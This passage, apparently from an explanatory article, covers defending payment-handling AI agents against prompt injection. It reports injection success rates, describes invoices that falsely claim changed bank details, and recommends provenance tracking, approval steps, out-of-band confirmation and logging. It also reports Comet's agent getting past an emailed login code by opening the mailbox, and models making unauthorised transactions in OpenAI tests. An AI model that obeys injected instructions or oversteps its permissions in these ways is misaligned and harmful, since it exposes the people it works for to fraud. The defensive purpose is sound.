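Much of the disagreement is really about how low a rate is low enough. Anthropic's figure for a single attempt against Opus 5 is 0.2%. For a department that receives one malicious invoice a year, that may be a smaller risk than the clerk's own mistakes. For an attacker who can send an equally strong email to 100,000 agents, it amounts to about 200 successes:

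*100,000 agents × 0.2% = 200*

An agent that perfectly obeyed the ranking of instructions would still be vulnerable to the false statements that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, such as an invoice's claim that the supplier has changed banks. To handle such a claim, the software needs information that training cannot provide about where the account number came from and whether anyone has confirmed it.

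The falling rates are a good reason to choose a recent model, but they don't justify giving it more permissions than it needs. An agent that summarises news articles can reasonably rely on training alone, since a failure would do little harm. One that can move money should have limits that still hold if an injection succeeds.

### What a person can still do

People have to set many of these limits, and they can do this well. SA-CUA relies on the user to list trusted websites and contacts before the agent starts. In the accounts department, a manager could decide which records the agent may open, how much it may pay, and which bank details count as confirmed. The manager can spend an afternoon on these decisions, ask colleagues for advice, and decide without an attacker's text in front of them.

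The experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed that supervisors also make better decisions when the software shows the source of a request. A design such as CaMeL already records where each value came from, so it could easily include the source in an approval prompt. The clerk would then see that a new account number came from an attachment received that morning, and that no manager had confirmed it.

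Approval is most useful for a small number of actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI's confirmation policy tells its agents when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase. In OpenAI's tests of office work, the policy reduced the share of tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised transaction from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's share from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tasks tested the models with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, not specifically with injections. The policy also relies on the model to recognise when to ask, and a model that has accepted an attacker's instruction may not. The surrounding software should therefore require approval for payments and changes to bank details.

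The person also needs to check the request through a channel the attacker can't influence. If a manager confirms a new account number by replying to the invoice, the attacker will answer, and the attacker may also answer calls to the number printed on it. The agent shouldn't have access to the confirmation either, since Comet's agent got past an emailed login code by opening the mailbox. Calling the number already in the supplier's record avoids both problems. If the department receives 500 invoices a month and three of them announce a new bank account, the manager needs to make only three calls.

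Security staff can look for attacks that haven't worked yet. David C recommends recording what the model reads, what it produces and which tools it uses, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it succeeds. A series of refused attempts to edit the same supplier's record would be worth investigating even if no money had left the account.
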